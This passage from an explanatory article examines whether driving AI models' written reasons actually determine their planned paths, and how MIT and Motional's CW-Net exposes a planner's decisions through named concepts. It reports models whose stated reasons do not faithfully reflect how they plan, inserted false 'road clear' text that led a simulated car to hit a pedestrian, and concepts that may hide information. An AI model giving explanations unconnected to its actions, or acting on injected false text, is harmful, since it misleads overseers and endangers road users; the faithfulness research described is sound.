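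### Changing the words to see whether the path changes

A more direct test is to edit the reason and leave the pictures alone. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models. They deleted the reason, replaced it with rows of full stops, or rewrote it to give a different decision. A model may react to any new wording, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning:

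effect of an edit = D(edited reason) − D(paraphrase)

D is the average distance between the new path and the one the model planned from its own reason. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The results, in metres, were:

| Model | Reason deleted | Replaced by full stops | Decision changed | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
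| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, removing the text had a larger effect than changing its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 followed the meaning most closely, but changing the decision still moved its path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did.

A small effect isn't always a fault, because a good driving model shouldn't follow a sentence that puts a lorry on the right when the cameras show it on the left. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) reduced this conflict by testing ORION on an empty road in a driving simulator. At every step of the drive, they inserted a reason that ORION had produced while braking. This shortened the planned path by an average of 0.44 m over three seconds. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 m, and the single word "depicts",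 repeated, by 0.85 m, so ORION's path depends on the text but not on its meaning.

Yet ORION's stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed matched its planned speed between 74% and 100% of the time, depending on the situation, which was generally better than the Alpamayo models. A reason and a path can agree because both come from the same images, so someone who checked only for agreement would have picked the wrong model as the most faithful.

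Alpamayo-1.5's planned path changed according to the meaning of the inserted sentence. On the empty road, a sentence about a pedestrian shortened the path by 0.35 m over two seconds, and a sentence telling it to accelerate lengthened the path by 0.08 m. When Nguyen and colleagues kept inserting a sentence about a car ahead, the simulated vehicle travelled 20 m less in 5.9 seconds than it did without the sentence.

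Because the model's stated reasons affect the path it takes, they are more informative but also more dangerous. The researchers next put a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text saying that the road was clear. The vehicle hit the pedestrian in all four trials, and in three of four when the pedestrian stood in the middle of the lane. It always stopped for a parked car that filled the lane, and without the false text it stopped for all of these obstacles. If the model generates the same false text itself, it could cause a crash.

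Alpamayo had learned from real roads, so the simulator's pictures were unfamiliar to it, and it may have relied more on text than usual. Nguyen and colleagues treat the measured effects as an upper limit. They also found effects three to five times weaker in the released version of Alpamayo-R1, which hadn't received the reinforcement learning meant to tie its reasons to its paths.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model's path went in the direction given in its reasons. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about as often as expected by chance. But the test may understate how well the Alpamayo models' paths match their reasons. Those reasons often describe small movements within a lane, and a car that moves slightly right on a left-hand bend still ends up to the left of where it was heading.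 AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths typically ended 7 m apart, which suggests that many were full turns, where the side is much clearer.

In another test, Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to erase the object named in a model's reason for its path. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, so the reasons did depend on the images. However, the new path didn't always match the new reason.

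### Reasons as a warning signal

Even an unfaithful reason could be useful if it changed whenever the driving was about to go wrong. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested this by applying eight kinds of sensor disturbance to 1,996 driving clips. Alpamayo-R1's path errors were larger when its written reason changed. Across the eight disturbances, changed reasons and path errors had a correlation of 0.99, but that figure is based on only eight averages and can't show how reliable the signal is for a single picture. The test also compared each disturbed clip with a clean copy, which a car in real fog wouldn't have.

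The signal can also fail completely. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites tests in which small changes to the images altered Alpamayo-R1's path, sometimes enough to cause a collision, while the reason it gave stayed the same.

Another option is to check the reason against the path as the car drives, which *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) investigates. This is hard because the reason refers to things in the scene, such as a lorry to pass, while the path is a list of coordinates. A reason can also pass this check without having influenced the path, as ORION shows.

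Training can improve the reasons a driving model gives for its path. Foutter and colleagues trained a second network, Pinocchio, to check whether each step of a written reason fits the picture, the step before it and the path. Rewarding a driving model for passing these checks raised its faithfulness score by 18% compared with rewarding only accurate paths, and by 4% compared with the best existing method. But Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass every check and still calculate its path some other way.

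*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) uses better training examples. It takes its reasons from the internal record of a rule-based planner, including the constraints and safety checks that determined the path. Those reasons correctly explain the planner's paths, but a network that learns to copy them could still learn the reasons and the paths separately.

### How CW-Net works

CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network) has no path from input to output that bypasses its explanation. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the robotaxi company Motional built it. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the final paper in 2026.

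CW-Net explains the planner in a modular system. The planner receives a description of the scene, s, which includes the road users, the map and the route. One network, G, proposes several paths, τ₁ to τₖ. Another, H, turns the scene into a list of numbers, and a third, E, combines these with each path. A final layer, R, gives each path a score:

rᵢ = R(E(H(s), τᵢ))

The car follows the path with the highest score. Motional trained this planner on 80 hours of expert driving to give the highest scores to paths like those a person would take. The numbers that E passes to R have no names, which makes the score opaque.

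Kenny and colleagues replaced R with two new layers. The first, C, converts the unnamed numbers into values for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second, R′, calculates the score from those values alone:

rᵢ′ = R′(C(E(H(s), τᵢ)))

Here is an invented example with two paths and two concepts, in which R′ counts the first concept double:

| Path | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to cyclist | Score |
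|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Stop | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

CW-Net applies the concept bottleneck from the previous section to a planner that already works. For example, the car stops and the dashboard shows "approaching stopped vehicle" at 90%.

During training, the researchers left H, G and E unchanged. They trained C on scenes with labels for the type of situation, and R′ to choose the same path as the original planner. The usual formula for the second task, called cross-entropy, is

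loss = −ln(e^(r′ of the original choice) ÷ sum of e^(r′) over all paths)

If the original planner also chose to stop in the example, the loss is −ln(6.69 ÷ 8.33), or 0.22. If it chose to carry on, the loss is 1.62, and training adjusts the two new layers to reduce it.

### Good driving from poor labels

In simulated drives based on nuPlan, a public collection of recorded driving, CW-Net's results differed from the original planner's by less than 1% on every measure. The original planner was competitive with the best entries in the nuPlan contest, although it was slightly weak at setting off from a stop. Tomov (2026), who works for Motional and helped develop CW-Net, describes the original in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* as an earlier experimental planner with notable gaps. Adding the concepts therefore had almost no effect on this planner's performance, but it might reduce a stronger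 planner's performance more.

The concept labels were much less accurate. On new scenes, the preprint reports an average precision of 23% and recall of 77%. If the concept "close to cyclist" had exactly these figures, then for every 100 scenes with a cyclist nearby, CW-Net would recognise 77 and also wrongly report a nearby cyclist in about 258 other scenes.

The final version of CW-Net learned from 130 million examples. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes its concepts as accurate in a wide range of settings, but The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the paper's supplementary results still show errors in classifying concepts.

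A wrong label can still be faithful to the planner's decision. If the planner stops because the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" is high, that value caused the stop, even on an empty road. But if the "close to cyclist" label usually appears when there is no cyclist, its name is a poor description of whatever the planner has detected.

### Three tests with a safety driver

Kenny and colleagues put CW-Net in a real car on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver sat behind the wheel, and a screen showed the detected objects, the planned path and the concept percentages.

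In one test, which used a variant of CW-Net's architecture, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the screen showed a high value for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car further from some parked cars, the value fell and the car set off, which is the best evidence that the parked cars mattered. They were really there, so the fault seems to have been excessive caution in the planner.

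Elsewhere, the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but CW-Net's "approaching stopped vehicle" concept peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same spot, with nearly the same pattern of speed and concept values, so the cone wasn't the cause. Tomov attributes the error to the experimental planner and its training data, which would put the fault in the planner rather than in perception. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can't show what in the scene triggered the concept.

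In the third test, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began switching on the self-driving system at lower speeds. The researchers later found that perception had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit one. A separate set of fixed rules overrode the planner and stopped the car, as in the runtime assurance designs described earlier.

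In this test, perception was correct, the planner was at fault and the fixed rules prevented the collision. Someone watching only the car's behaviour would have credited the planner with all the safe stops. The follow-up analysis settled the matter, as the percentage alone was weak evidence because CW-Net often misses concepts that are present.

The test also shows that a faithful explanation of the planner may not explain what the car does. None of the concepts could explain the stop, because the rules that caused it were outside CW-Net. A passenger who saw a high value for one of the concepts at that moment would have drawn the wrong conclusion about why the car stopped.

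### Do the explanations help people predict the car?

One driver's change of mind isn't much evidence, so Kenny and colleagues showed the three situations to 120 people online. One group saw CW-Net's explanations and the other saw generic ones. Everyone rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief, for example that the car had stopped because of the cone.

People's agreement with the mistaken belief averaged 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), and at 1.58 standard deviations it is very large by the usual standards. If the ratings were normally distributed, a random person who saw the explanations would agree less with the belief than a random person who didn't about 87% of the time.

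But the task was easy in one respect, because the explanations directly contradicted the belief that people were rating. A persuasive but false explanation might have lowered the ratings too. The researchers also chose situations where CW-Net had been informative. Because so many concept labels were wrong, a fair test would include stops where the screen showed something misleading.

MIT News reports that larger online studies for the final paper used real situations from roads in Las Vegas, and that CW-Net's explanations significantly improved people's ability to predict what the car would do. Predicting the car's behavior is closer to what a safety driver needs, but a significant improvement isn't necessarily a large one. Participants at a computer also had nothing else to watch, unlike a safety driver on the road.

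### What the concepts leave out

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations "causally faithful", and by design this is true of the planner's last step, but everything before that step is still opaque. Nobody can tell from H and E why a concept's value is high, or from the perception network why an object is missing from the scene description. In the Tempe crash, a layer like CW-Net's might have shown how the planner responded each time the perception system reclassified Elaine Herzberg, but it couldn't have explained why the system reclassified her.

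The values may also contain more information than their names suggest, a problem called information leakage. De Santis, a researcher whom MIT News interviewed for a separate article on concept-based models, warns that a model trained for performance "might secretly use concepts we are unaware of".

CW-Net's equations make some leakage unavoidable. Whether the car is close to a cyclist at a given moment is a fact about the scene, so it's the same for every path the planner is considering. If C output only such facts, every path would have the same concept values and the same score, and the planner couldn't choose between them. The values therefore have to differ from path to path, as in the invented example, where "approaching stopped vehicle" is 0.2 for one path and 0.9 for the other. Part of each value must reflect how good the path is, which the name on the screen doesn't indicate.

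The driving results also suggest that the values carry useful information that their names don't describe. CW-Net drives almost as well as the original planner, even though labels that are usually wrong when they appear would be a poor basis for choosing a path.

The researchers could find out by changing a concept's value by hand. In the test with the cone, for example, they could hold "approaching stopped vehicle" at zero for every path and see whether the planner still chose to stop. They could also replace the values with the correct labels for the scene and measure how much worse the car drove. A large drop would mean the planner had been relying on the hidden part.

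### Explanations without a driver

A display of CW-Net's probabilities can't warn a driver if the car has none, and it can distract a safety driver from the road. At 30 mph, a car travels 27 m in the two seconds it might take to read the percentages. According to The Rundown AI, CW-Net's project page describes it as a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner. The page also says that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a commercial display would have to avoid distracting them.

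The developers' best reply is that engineers can also use the explanations and don't have to react within seconds. They can record the concept values on every drive and look afterwards for stops that don't make sense, such as one where the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" was high but perception listed no such vehicle. They can do the same in simulation, before anyone is at risk. Kenny and colleagues suggest that the low value for cyclists may also point to too few cyclists in the training data, which engineers could correct.

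Engineers could have found the cyclist fault without CW-Net. The planner receives a list of objects, so they could have deleted the cyclist from the list and run the planner again. An unchanged path would have shown that the planner was ignoring the cyclist. This test works even on a completely opaque network, but someone has to suspect a problem before running it. A car that stops safely every time gives little reason for suspicion, whereas CW-Net's reading below 1% gave the driver a reason to suspect a fault.
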